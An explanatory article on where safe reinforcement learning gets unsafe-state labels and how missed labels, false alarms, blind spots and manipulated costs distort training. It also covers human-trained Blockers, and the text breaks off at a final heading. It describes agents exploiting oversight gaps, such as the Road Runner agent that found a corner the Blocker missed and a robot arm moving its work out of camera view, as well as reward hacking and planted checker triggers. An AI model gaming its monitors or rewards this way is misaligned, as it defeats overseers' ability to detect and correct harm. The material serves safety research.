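# Where safe reinforcement learning gets its unsafe-state labels, and what wrong labels do to the agent

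## What an unsafe-state signal is and how training uses it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually comes to favour the actions that score well. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent should also avoid situations that people regard as unacceptable. This requires an unsafe-state signal, which is anything that indicates to the agent, during training or in use, that a state or an action is unsafe. The signal can come from a contact sensor, a person with a stop button, a line of simulator code or another trained model.

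OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a suite of simulated test environments, gives the example of a robot arm in a factory that learns to assemble widgets while people work nearby. The state is the situation at one moment, including the arm's joint angles and speeds and the positions of the parts and of anyone within reach. An action is what the arm does next, such as applying a small torque to each joint. Each action leads to a new state and brings a reward, say one point per finished widget. An episode is one run from a starting position to a stopping point, and the policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward per episode. Early in training the policy is close to random, so the arm may flail and hit someone nearby, and the widget reward does nothing to discourage this.

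### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard way to add the missing part is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost c, which counts unsafe events separately from reward, and a limit d. For the robot arm, c could be 1 at every step in which the arm strikes a person and 0 at every other step. The agent's problem is then:

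maximise over π: E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here π is the policy, r the reward, E the average over the episodes that the policy produces, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed this as the common formalism for the field in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym. One of their arguments was that a cost for hitting a human stays relevant whatever the robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling widgets is of little use for the next task.

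The limit applies to an average, so it is a fairly weak guarantee. With no discounting and d = 0.1, an arm that strikes someone for one step in one episode out of ten satisfies the constraint. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) contrasts this with pointwise safety, which requires the condition to hold at every time step. Benchmarks are looser still. *CRAX* (2026), a test suite, counts a policy as safe when its cost stays below 25 per episode, averaged over 128 evaluation episodes. Where each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, a policy with 24 unsafe steps in every episode would pass.

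The formula also assumes a correct cost at every step and a known limit. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) note in *TraCeS* that safe reinforcement learning methods typically assume both. A real factory floor provides neither, so someone has to choose the limit d, and a person or system has to produce the cost c. The resulting signal can miss an unsafe state or action, marking it safe, or raise a false alarm by marking a safe one unsafe. The effect of each error on the agent depends on how training uses the signal.

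### Four uses of the signal

The simplest use is a fixed penalty. The designer picks a number λ before training, and the agent maximises r − λc. In OpenAI's example, a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision, so reckless driving remains profitable if the pay is high enough. Ray and colleagues add that a designer cannot check the trade-off before training. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too severe a penalty may leave the agent unable to learn anything. *Position* (2025) argues for constraints over fixed penalties but accepts that a penalty is often the more natural choice for something people want to discourage or trade off rather than forbid. Under this scheme, a miss lets the arm strike someone and keep its full reward, so training reinforces the movement if it saved time. A false alarm penalises a harmless movement, and with enough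 false alarms and a heavy penalty, standing still becomes the best policy.

Constrained methods let the penalty move instead. People set the acceptable cost, and after each batch of episodes the algorithm updates the penalty weight, now called the Lagrange multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − d))

where η is a step size. The multiplier keeps rising while measured cost exceeds the limit and falls once cost drops below it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this rule as what control engineers call integral control, which reacts to accumulated error and tends to overshoot. In their experiments cost and multiplier swung up and down a quarter of a cycle apart, and the agent broke the limit repeatedly along the way. They damped the swings by adding terms that respond to the current size of the violation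 and to its trend.

Researchers are still working on the timing of the penalty. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that a common smoothed version of the multiplier stays at zero until mean cost exceeds the limit, and can lag behind the policy when cost estimates arrive late. Their method adds a second average, weighted towards high-reward episodes, to the mean cost and switches the penalty on when the sum exceeds the limit. If the limit is 25, a mean cost of 15 and a weighted average of 12 add up to 27, so the penalty is already active. On HASARD, a benchmark with first-person camera views, the method earned more reward than the human baseline in six of eighteen settings while staying within the cost budget. But even a better multiplier depends on the cost it receives. When the signal misses unsafe states, measured cost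 falls, so the multiplier settles too low and the agent does more real harm than the limit allows. False alarms raise measured cost, which makes the agent give up reward to meet a limit it had already met.

Penalties and multipliers shape what the agent learns to do over many episodes, while blocking acts on individual actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the shield for learning agents, a component placed between the agent and its environment and computed in advance from a written safety rule and a simplified model of that environment. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. Safety filters do a similar job, sometimes with a learned check. The filter in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues,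 2026) replaces a rejected action with the closest one that the check accepts. A miss here lets a dangerous action through unchanged. A false alarm blocks a harmless action, and because the agent never carries that action out, it never gathers the experience that would show the block to be a mistake.

The fourth use turns a label about the present into a forecast. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the discounted probability of future failure for each state and action. Its only safety input is an indicator I(s), equal to 1 if the robot has fallen or dropped its object and 0 otherwise. The critic learns to satisfy

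Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. In a failure state the value is 1. In every other state it is the discounted average of the value one step later, so risk travels backwards from the failure. With γ = 0.9, a certain collision three steps ahead gives about 0.73, and one ten steps ahead about 0.35. The agent then gives zero probability to any action whose value exceeds a chosen threshold. *Recovery RL* (2020) builds its critic the same way and uses it to decide when a separate recovery policy should take over.

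A critic estimates each state's value from the values of the states that follow it, so a wrong label also distorts the values of earlier states. A miss makes the states leading to the harm look safer than they are, and a false alarm keeps the agent off paths that lead to a harmless state. A critic can also raise false alarms when its labels are correct. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that a critic trained on all of the agent's past behaviour, including its early random actions, may rate a cautious action as dangerous because reckless actions followed it. They therefore trained the critic on episodes in which it was already screening the agent's actions. By contrast, *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) deliberately overestimates the probability of failure, accepting more false alarms to reduce misses.

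### Where the labels come from

Sources of the signal differ in what they can observe and when they respond. The last row of the table covers language models, where a second model often grades the first one's answers.

| Source | What it observes | When the label arrives | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | The live scene, a recording, or selected states and actions | During the action, between episodes, or once per episode | Human time for every label |
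| Learned classifiers | Sensor readings or camera images | Every step or every few steps | Labelled training data, then little per label |
| Shields | A simplified description of the state | Before the action takes effect | A written rule, a model of the environment and computation in advance |
| Simulators | The full simulated state | Usually at the step where the event happens | Work on the cost function, then almost nothing per label |
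| Language model judges | The text of a request and an answer | Usually after the answer is complete | One model call per label |

Most of the other sources ultimately depend on people, since somebody has to write the rule or label the training data. In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) study how to ask people directly, using the example of a cleaning robot that must not roll off the stairs or vacuum up its owner's possessions. They argue that owners find it more natural to answer "safe" or "unsafe" than to give a number, and that the robot should ask its questions between episodes because it may not be able to wait for an answer before acting. Yes-or-no answers carry less information than numeric scores, though. Scores that fall steadily towards zero show roughly where the boundary lies, but when the "safe" answers are far from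 the "unsafe" ones, the robot can't tell which states in between are safe.

The algorithm in that paper provably never takes an unsafe action during training, but the proof rests on strong assumptions. The designer must know one safe policy from the start (for the cleaning robot, staying put), the true safety rule must be among the candidates under consideration, and every answer must be correct. The algorithm discards any candidate rule that conflicts with an answer, so a single wrong answer can make it discard the true rule.

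### Random error, delay and misspecification

Labels can also be wrong for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Some errors are random. For example, a camera system that tracks people around the robot arm might lose them in one frame out of fifty because of glare. Checking a second camera or several frames in a row would catch most of these failures, provided the glare does not affect them all at once.

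A delayed label is correct but arrives late. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, explain that cost in driving benchmarks usually becomes nonzero only at the moment of collision, so a car heading for a barrier receives no warning, and the multiplier changes only after the episode ends. A critic can propagate the collision cost back to earlier states, but only after collisions have happened. They tried to get an earlier signal from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description, using texts such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". On a simulated race track, they found no CLIP signal that rose during the 1 to 40 steps before a collision.

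Their method cut the share of episodes with very high cost from 31.6% to 19.4% on the hardest of three traffic settings, but anticipation probably doesn't explain the improvement. The CLIP term had a negligible effect on the multiplier, and the share more than doubled on the easiest setting, from 14.0% to 32.7%. Some of the improvement on the hardest setting may come from cars that barely drove, since 28.6% of episodes there combined zero cost with very low reward, against 5.2% under the standard method.

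A misspecified signal works as designed but marks the wrong states. Low and colleagues give the example of a cost for time spent outside the lane. Leaving the lane at low speed to avoid a pothole or an animal is acceptable, but the same deviation at high speed on a clear road is not. A fixed cost with a fixed threshold treats the two alike. More data does not help, because the additional labels contain the same mistake.

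Critics of the CMDP have long objected that if designers can get rewards wrong, they can get costs wrong too, so constraints merely move the problem. Ray and colleagues answered that the techniques for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs, and conjectured that a separate list of prohibitions would be easier to learn and to transfer between tasks. That seems plausible for "do not strike a human", but much less so for a rule like the lane rule, where what counts as a violation depends on the context.

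### Unsafe states and doomed states

The difference between unsafe and doomed states affects every method above. In an unsafe state, the harm is already happening, such as when the arm is in contact with a person. In a doomed state, nothing has gone wrong yet, but no sequence of actions can prevent the harm. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) describes a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the curb. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 31 metres to stop from that speed, so if it can only brake in a straight line, it became doomed about 30 metres earlier. A signal that marks only contact with the curb would label the car safe until it hit the curb.

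Researchers disagree on what to call such states. Eisele and colleagues follow viability theory, a branch of mathematics about staying within limits, and call the car safe but unviable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calls it irrecoverable and counts it as unsafe. The safety filter paper puts it in a third category, neither safe nor unsafe. The terms matter when people or classifiers produce the labels, because labelling the speeding car "safe" is correct under the first convention and a serious error under the second.

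Crashes are usually easy to label, but identifying irrecoverable states, from which a crash can no longer be avoided, requires knowledge of the environment's dynamics. Alshiekh and colleagues observe that a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before anything abnormal is detectable. The 2022 paper assumes that a violation always follows an irrecoverable state within a fixed number of steps, so a planner with a perfect model that looks far enough ahead can avoid both violations and irrecoverable states. Eisele and colleagues instead learn the model. They start from a definition of failure and some initial data, then train a filter inside the learned model to avoid both failures and regions where the model is uncertain. On a cart balancing a pole and a simulated walking robot, this reduced failures during training by at least two orders of magnitude compared with established methods.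 Engineers still supplied the definition of failure, and the filter treats it as correct.

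## How label errors change the limit an agent obeys

Even a signal that uses the right definition of failure will mislabel some steps. If the error rates are constant, simple arithmetic gives the limit the agent actually obeys. The numbers below are an illustration, not a published result.

### Constant error rates under a cost limit

Let u be the share of steps that the agent spends in unsafe states. The detection rate d is the probability that the signal flags an unsafe state, so it misses a share 1 − d of them. The false alarm rate f is the probability that it flags a safe state. The letter b now stands for the cost limit, expressed as a share of steps. Each flag adds 1 to the cost, so the average per step is

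measured cost = d·u + f·(1 − u)

Training keeps this number at or below b. As long as d is larger than f, solving for u gives

u ≤ (b − f) / (d − f)

With a limit of b = 0.05, the formula gives these results:

| Detection rate d | False alarm rate f | Unsafe steps the agent may take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 6.25% |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 3.85% |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | No policy meets the limit |

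In the second row, the signal misses a fifth of unsafe steps, so the agent can take a quarter more of them than intended. Adding a 2% false alarm rate more than offsets this, and the agent then takes fewer unsafe steps than intended. At a 6% false alarm rate, even a policy that never enters an unsafe state has a measured cost of 0.06, which is above the limit, so a Lagrange multiplier would keep rising indefinitely.

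False alarms have a large effect because safe steps far outnumber unsafe ones. Starting from d = 0.8 and f = 0, raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point lowers the obeyed limit by about 1.2 points, while reducing the detection rate by one point raises it by only 0.08. The two errors can also cancel. With d = 0.8 and f at about 0.0105, the agent obeys the intended 5% limit, even though a fifth of its unsafe steps go unflagged.

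Detection rates vary widely. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured them for automatic checkers used in training language models, which look for wrong answers rather than unsafe states. Unit tests for code flagged 82–91% of wrong answers, constraint checks on logic puzzles flagged 35–56%, and a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems flagged 9–13%. If safety signals had these detection rates and no false alarms, a 5% limit would become roughly 5.5–6.1%, 9–14% and 38–56%, respectively. The paper recommends trusting such a checker's rejections and treating the answers it accepts as unlabelled.

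Cost estimates can also be too low for reasons unrelated to the labels. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, identify underestimated future cost as a key reason why constrained agents break their limits during training. Their method stores the unsafe states an agent has visited and adds a cost when it returns to those regions. Missed labels also lower the estimates, but the method can't correct for a state that the signal has never flagged.

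### Constant error rates under a fixed penalty

Suppose an unsafe shortcut earns the agent extra reward g, and the agent receives a fixed penalty λ whenever the signal flags the shortcut. If the signal flags it with probability d, the average penalty is λ·d, so the agent gains from the shortcut whenever λ·d is below g. If g = 1 and λ = 1.1, the agent loses reward by taking the shortcut under perfect detection, but at d = 0.8 the average penalty is only 0.88 and the agent gains. Deterring the shortcut at that detection rate requires λ above 1.25.

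The larger penalty also means the agent loses more reward to false alarms, because it loses λ·f on average for each safe step. With λ = 1.25 and f = 0.02, that is 0.025 per step. If the robot arm needs 100 steps to assemble a widget worth one point, it earns 0.01 per step and loses two and a half times as much to false alarms.

False alarms favour standing still only if they are more likely while the arm is moving. If they are equally likely in every safe state and all episodes have the same length, every safe policy loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The penalty for the shortcut is then λ·(d − f) higher than for a safe route, so the noisy signal acts like a correct one with a smaller penalty. Under a cost limit, however, evenly spread false alarms always count towards the limit.

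Statisticians call d − f Youden's index, or J. It also appears in recent work on language models trained with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. There, a "false positive" is a wrong answer that earns the reward, which corresponds to a miss here, and a "false negative" corresponds to a false alarm. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analysed a training method that compares several answers to the same question. When J is positive, training moves the model towards correct answers, though more slowly than with a perfect checker. When J is zero the model learns nothing, and when J is negative it learns to prefer wrong answers.

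Experiments partly agree with the theory. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. In one, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J equal to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% when the rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when they flipped 30%, even though J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

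J also gives misses and false alarms equal weight, though they may not do equal harm. In a code-writing experiment with J fixed at 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report a score of 14.6 when most errors were misses and 16.0 when most were false alarms, compared with 20.8 with a clean signal. This suggests that misses do somewhat more harm at the same J, but the difference is small and comes from one setting.

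The pattern of errors matters as well as their rate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) flipped test results while training models to write code, keeping the error rate at 10% and changing only how the errors were grouped. The model Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.900 without noise, 0.891 when they flipped the results for all answers to a question together, and 0.864 when they flipped each answer's results independently.

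Flipping every label in a group reverses every comparison within it, so at an error rate p, the average learning signal keeps its direction but shrinks to 1 − 2p times its original size. Flipping labels independently scrambles the comparisons within a group. These results come from two to six training runs per setting, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Plesner and colleagues also tried unequal rates of the two errors, but they caution that they cannot tell from their design which kind is worse in general.

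### Correcting for known error rates

An engineer who knows d and f can compensate by adjusting the limit. To keep the true share of unsafe steps at b, the measured limit should be d·b + f·(1 − b). With d = 0.8 and f = 0.02, a true limit of 5% requires a measured limit of 5.9%. With f = 0.06, where no policy could meet an uncorrected limit of 5%, the measured limit should be 9.7%.

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, correct each label instead. Their method replaces the observed reward with a surrogate whose average equals the true reward. For a cost of 0 or 1, the surrogate is

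corrected cost = (flag − f) / (d − f)

where flag is 1 if the signal fires and 0 otherwise. With d = 0.8 and f = 0.02, a flagged step counts as 1.256 and an unflagged step as −0.026. In an unsafe state the average is 0.8 × 1.256 − 0.2 × 0.026, which is 1. In a safe state the positive and negative parts cancel and the average is 0.

The correction removes the bias but adds noise. Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning, a basic algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, still converges to the best policy when it uses the surrogate. Their upper bound on the number of samples needed grows by a factor of 1/(d − f)². This factor is about 1.6 for the rates above, but 25 for a poor signal with d = 0.5 and f = 0.3. As d approaches f, the variance grows without limit and the method stops working.

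In experiments on five Atari games, the correction raised average scores by 84.6% at a noise level of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%, even though the algorithm estimated the error rates itself. In some cases, though, the correction failed. On Seaquest at 30% noise, the corrected agent scored 262 and the uncorrected one 409.

The proof assumes a finite set of states and error rates that are known and identical in every state. To estimate unknown rates, the algorithm collects repeated labels for the same state and action, treats the majority label as correct, and counts how often the other labels disagree with it. This requires the true reward to be the same on every visit. It also fails for an unsafe state that the signal always labels "safe", because the majority label is then wrong and the algorithm records no error. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed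 Rewards* (2024) extended the approach to continuous rewards and to errors large enough to change which policy is best, but it still describes the errors with a single table of probabilities.

### Errors concentrated in one kind of state

Real label errors tend to cluster. Suppose the camera watching the robot arm detects 95% of contacts above the workbench but none below its edge, which is out of view. Before training, 95% of unsafe steps are contacts above the workbench. The table shows how the detection rate changes as the policy changes, with unsafe steps counted per 1,000 steps.

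| Stage | Visible contacts | Hidden contacts | Flagged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95 | 5 | about 90 | 90% |
| Partway through | 10 | 5 | 9.5 | 63% |
| Visible contacts gone | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Agent works below the bench | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

A 5% limit restricts only the contacts the camera can see, to about 5.3% of steps, and places no limit on hidden ones. If reaching below the bench saves time, training reinforces it. By the last row, the arm strikes people as often as it did at the start, but the camera flags no contacts. An engineer who tested the camera before training would not foresee this, because they would measure a detection rate of about 90%, and the formula for constant rates would then predict an obeyed limit of about 5.5%. Checking flagged steps would never uncover the problem, so someone would have to inspect a sample of unflagged steps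 and repeat the inspection as the policy changes.

The most direct experimental evidence comes from language models. Gupta and Joshi describe a study on arithmetic tasks in which the researchers planted faults in the checker. When the word "python" triggered a false acceptance, the share of correct first answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because the model did not learn to exploit it. The loss of accuracy depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought and how often the model produced it before training. A fault in the labels may therefore do little harm if the agent never finds it, but it can ruin the policy if the agent finds it early.

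Detection can also decline without a planted fault. In another study in the review, a checker without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers, but this rate fell to 17% as the models producing the answers became stronger. The study compared fixed models, and according to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has directly measured how far such tests understate exploitable errors during training.

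Persistent errors limit how far the encouraging results on random noise apply to safety signals. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping up to 20% of groups lowered performance by less than one percentage point on average, although their confidence interval at 20% allows a loss of nearly three. Their controlled tests drew new errors every time a question came up, so they contained no persistent blind spots like that of the camera below the bench, which makes the same mistake every time.

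### What an agent can learn from a corrupted signal

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, showed that, without further assumptions, an agent cannot work out for itself which labels are wrong. The agent they studied observes a reward in each state that may differ from the true reward. Their results apply to safety costs once a penalty makes those costs part of the reward. They measured performance by regret, the true reward the agent loses compared with the best policy for its actual environment.

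Their impossibility proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which the true reward of every state and the corruption are both reversed, so the agent observes the same numbers in both. Whatever the agent does, its true rewards in the two environments add up to a constant, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. If every combination of true reward and corruption is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is therefore at least half that of the worst policy.

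That theorem allows every state to be corrupt, which is worse than most real situations. Everitt and colleagues also proved that agents can fail under much milder conditions, where the agent can move freely between states and stay where it likes, most states have fairly high true reward, and at most two states are corrupt. An agent that maximises observed reward can still settle permanently in a corrupt state with almost no true reward. An agent that knows about the possible corruption and tries to maximise true reward can do the same, because it cannot tell which states are corrupt. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the regret can reach 0.99 per step out of a possible 1.

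The agent often prefers corrupt states. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game earned a high observed reward by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but it lost every race.

One solution is to give the agent information about a state while the agent is in a different one. If sensor faults corrupt what the agent sees from at most q states, it can still learn the true reward of any state that it can assess from one trusted state, or from more than 2q states by majority vote. For the robot arm, a person in another room could review footage from a second camera. Standard reinforcement learning meets this condition only if no state is corrupt, because the agent learns about a state only while it is there.

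Another partial remedy is quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of taking the one with the highest observed reward. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, regret is at most about 0.06, under the same assumptions about free movement and plentiful reward. This method is better suited to limiting lost reward than to preventing physical harm, because the agent may still pick a corrupt state, stay there and injure someone even when average regret is low.

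In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) assumed instead that true rewards change smoothly between neighbouring states, while corrupt rewards stand out as spikes. Their algorithm finds states whose rewards differ too much from those of nearby states and replaces those rewards with cautious estimates. In a small grid world, an agent trained on corrupt rewards observed a total reward of 73, but its true reward was 48. With the algorithm, its true reward was 64, the same as that of an agent trained on true rewards, but it needed 1.8 times as many episodes.

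Many safety costs do not fit this assumption. The cost of hitting a person jumps from 0 to 1 at the moment of contact, so a correct label may look like a spike. A blind spot that covers a whole region may look smooth except at its edges.

### Small and targeted changes to costs

The size of an error and the state in which it occurs also matter. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, Huang and Zhu (2019) studied an attacker who falsifies the costs that a Q-learning agent receives. They assumed finite numbers of states and actions, and their mathematics applies equally to accidental errors if the false cost is bounded and always the same for a given state and action.

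In this setting, the learned values change by at most the largest change in cost divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. An error of 0.1 in the costs therefore shifts the learned values by at most 0.5 when γ = 0.8, and by at most 10 when γ = 0.99.

A small change in values can still produce a completely different policy. The agent chooses the action with the lowest expected total cost, so if two actions are nearly tied, a tiny error can reverse the choice. The safety margin depends on the gap between the best action and its alternatives. Huang and Zhu calculated this margin for a simulated reservoir with three water levels, where the agent decides whether to open or close a valve. True costs ranged from −10 to 30. The correct policy opens the valve at the highest level. To cause an overflow, an attacker has to make the agent close it there without changing its other choices. Huang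 and Zhu showed that this requires changing at least one cost by 3.532 or more.

That guarantee offers little protection when an unsafe state is persistently labeled safe. Changing a label from 1 to 0 is the largest error possible in a 0/1 signal, and with a fixed penalty λ, it removes all of λ from the cost. Errors in one state can also affect decisions in others. In the reservoir example, falsifying the cost at the middle water level could make the agent open the valve at the lowest level, where it should save water. An attacker who could change only the costs at the highest level, but could set them to any value, could always make the agent adopt one particular harmful policy, whatever the true costs at the other levels.

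*Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, a later chapter by Huang and Zhu (2020), proves a similar bound for temporal-difference learning, which estimates the future cost of a fixed policy. The bound has the same factor of 1/(1 − γ), but it weights each label error by how often the policy visits the state. An error in a rarely visited state therefore adds little to the bound until the policy changes and visits that state more often. With γ = 0.9 and all other labels correct, hidden contacts on 0.5% of steps can cause a visit-weighted root-mean-square error of at most about 0.7 in the cost estimate. Once the arm has moved its work below the bench and hidden contacts make up 10% of steps, the bound rises to about 3.2.

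## Human overseers who block unsafe actions

A person watching the robot arm could walk round the workbench and see the contacts that the camera misses. They could also stop the arm before it touched anyone, which would provide the label before any harm occurred. But they would have to watch constantly during a training run that may last millions of steps. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a few hours of watching could be enough.

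### The experiment on Atari games

The researchers had a person oversee an agent as it learned to play one of three Atari games. At each frame the agent proposed an action, and the overseer allowed or blocked it. When the overseer blocked an action, the game received a safe one instead, and the agent received a penalty in place of its reward. Two of the researchers served as overseers and slowed the games down so they could keep up.

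The program stored each state and proposed action, with a label for whether the overseer had blocked the action. After about 4.5 hours, Saunders and colleagues used these labels to train the Blocker, an image classifier that imitates the overseer's decisions. The Blocker then replaced the overseer, and training continued at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Nobody minds when an Atari agent dies, so the researchers had to declare certain events catastrophic.

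| Game | Catastrophe | Effect of a block | Result under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | The paddle moves up instead | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The agent's move goes ahead without the shot | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | The agent has to choose another action | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

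Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, and the Road Runner agent averaged 0.005 deaths per frame. The Blocker cut that rate by a factor of 50, to 0.0001, which still adds up to about 1,600 deaths over 16 million frames.

The agent could avoid all three catastrophes by changing course at the last moment, so the overseers only had to recognise an imminent event and needed no skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong would not have qualified, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. The results therefore provide little evidence about doomed states, from which the agent can no longer avoid a catastrophe.

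### Setting the Blocker's threshold

The Blocker outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each state and action, and blocks the action if the number exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Saunders and colleagues favoured a low threshold because a miss could be catastrophic. Their procedure is to start with a threshold so low that the Blocker stops many harmless actions, then raise it until the agent can learn the game.

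Suppose the Blocker gives a score of 0.9 to an obvious catastrophe, 0.2 to a less obvious one and 0.05 to a typical harmless action. A threshold of 0.5 misses the less obvious catastrophe, 0.1 catches both, and 0.01 blocks nearly every action. A catastrophe that looks unlike any in the training data might score 0.001, and no usable threshold would catch it.

The harm from a false alarm depends on which action replaces the blocked one. In Space Invaders, the agent loses one shot. In Road Runner, the agent has to choose again. The Blocker always allows the action it scores lowest so the agent always has a move, but this lets one action through even when all of them are dangerous.

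The researchers also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them. Those agents kept causing catastrophes at a low rate, even though the penalty in Pong and Road Runner was larger than anything an agent could earn in an episode. To find out why, the researchers measured how often a trained Pong agent attempted the forbidden move. It did so 0.012 times per episode during normal training and 0.003 times after they stopped it from learning. The rate reached zero when the agent also always took its most probable action. Always taking the most probable action did not help while the agent was still learning, and the rate was 0.079.

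This suggests that the agent forgets. Once it avoids the forbidden zone, it no longer receives the penalty, and later training gradually overwrites what it learned. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place as long as the agent keeps learning.

### How the Road Runner agent got past the Blocker

In Road Runner, the agent controls a bird that scores points by eating seed while a coyote chases it. Agents often learn to die at a moment that sends them back to repeat part of Level 1, where they score more than on the harder Level 2. A Blocker that prevented every death on Level 1 would remove this option.

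An early version of the Blocker failed after 16 million frames. Until then, the death rate had stayed low apart from a few spikes, and reward fell during those spikes, so the agent was not gaining from its deaths. The agent then began moving along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The Blocker failed to detect the danger, and the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Because these deaths raised the score, training reinforced the behaviour that led to them. This happens whenever a blocker's misses are concentrated in situations where the agent can gain reward.

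Saunders and colleagues then searched the 20,000 frames in the Blocker's training data for wrong labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

The comparison cannot separate the effect of cleaner labels from other possible causes of the improvement. Retraining a neural network can change its errors even when the labels stay the same. The agent's exploration is also random, so another agent might never have tried the top corner. The researchers do not report how many labels they changed, whether any of those labels applied to that corner, or how a Blocker retrained on the old labels would have performed.

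The researchers suspected that the Blocker failed because the top of the screen looks different from other positions. This suggests missing examples more than wrong labels, and correcting labels adds no new frames. A fairer test would train several Blockers on the old labels and several on the corrected ones, then run several agents against each.

In Pong, by contrast, the Blocker stopped every catastrophe, even when the researchers had previously rewarded the agent for entering the forbidden zone. The danger in Pong depends only on the paddle's height, so an agent can find few situations unlike those the Blocker was trained on.

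### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time needed to train a Blocker with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

The total time a person needs is t × ρ × N, where t is the time per frame, ρ is the number of frames the person watches for each catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, a frame took 0.8 seconds, one frame in 166 showed an attempted catastrophe, and 120 examples were enough. That gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

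The total was this low only because the untrained agent kept trying the forbidden move. After about 200,000 frames it had mostly learned not to, and tried it in only about one frame in 100,000, so an overseer would have to wait much longer for each example. At 0.8 seconds per frame, collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching. Even at 0.1 seconds per frame, which the researchers treat as the limit of human speed, it would take two weeks.

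Blocking also changes which situations the overseer sees. The Space Invaders agent starts on the left, and once the overseer had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed beyond that barrier for many episodes. The researchers estimated that collecting examples for the other two barriers would take about 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right.

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tried to get more from each hour of human supervision by changing the agent being supervised. Their agent learned a model of its environment and used it to plan, which gave the Blocker a more useful mix of examples. On a small grid world where the agent must stay out of the water, a Blocker trained on 1,000 human-supervised steps caught 100% of dangerous actions in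 a held-out test, compared with 96% for one trained on data from a standard agent.

The Blocker performed much worse during the agents' training than on held-out labels. The planning agent entered the water 22 times with its Blocker and 100 times without one. For the standard agent, the Blocker reduced the count only from 188 to 157. Prakash and colleagues do not explain the gap, but distribution shift is a likely cause, because the agents reached situations that the early labels did not cover. A high detection rate on held-out labels is therefore weak evidence that the human can stop supervising.

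In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders similarly concluded that if an agent meets some situations only late in training, a person has to watch throughout, or something has to detect the new situations and call the person back.

### What a takeover says about safety

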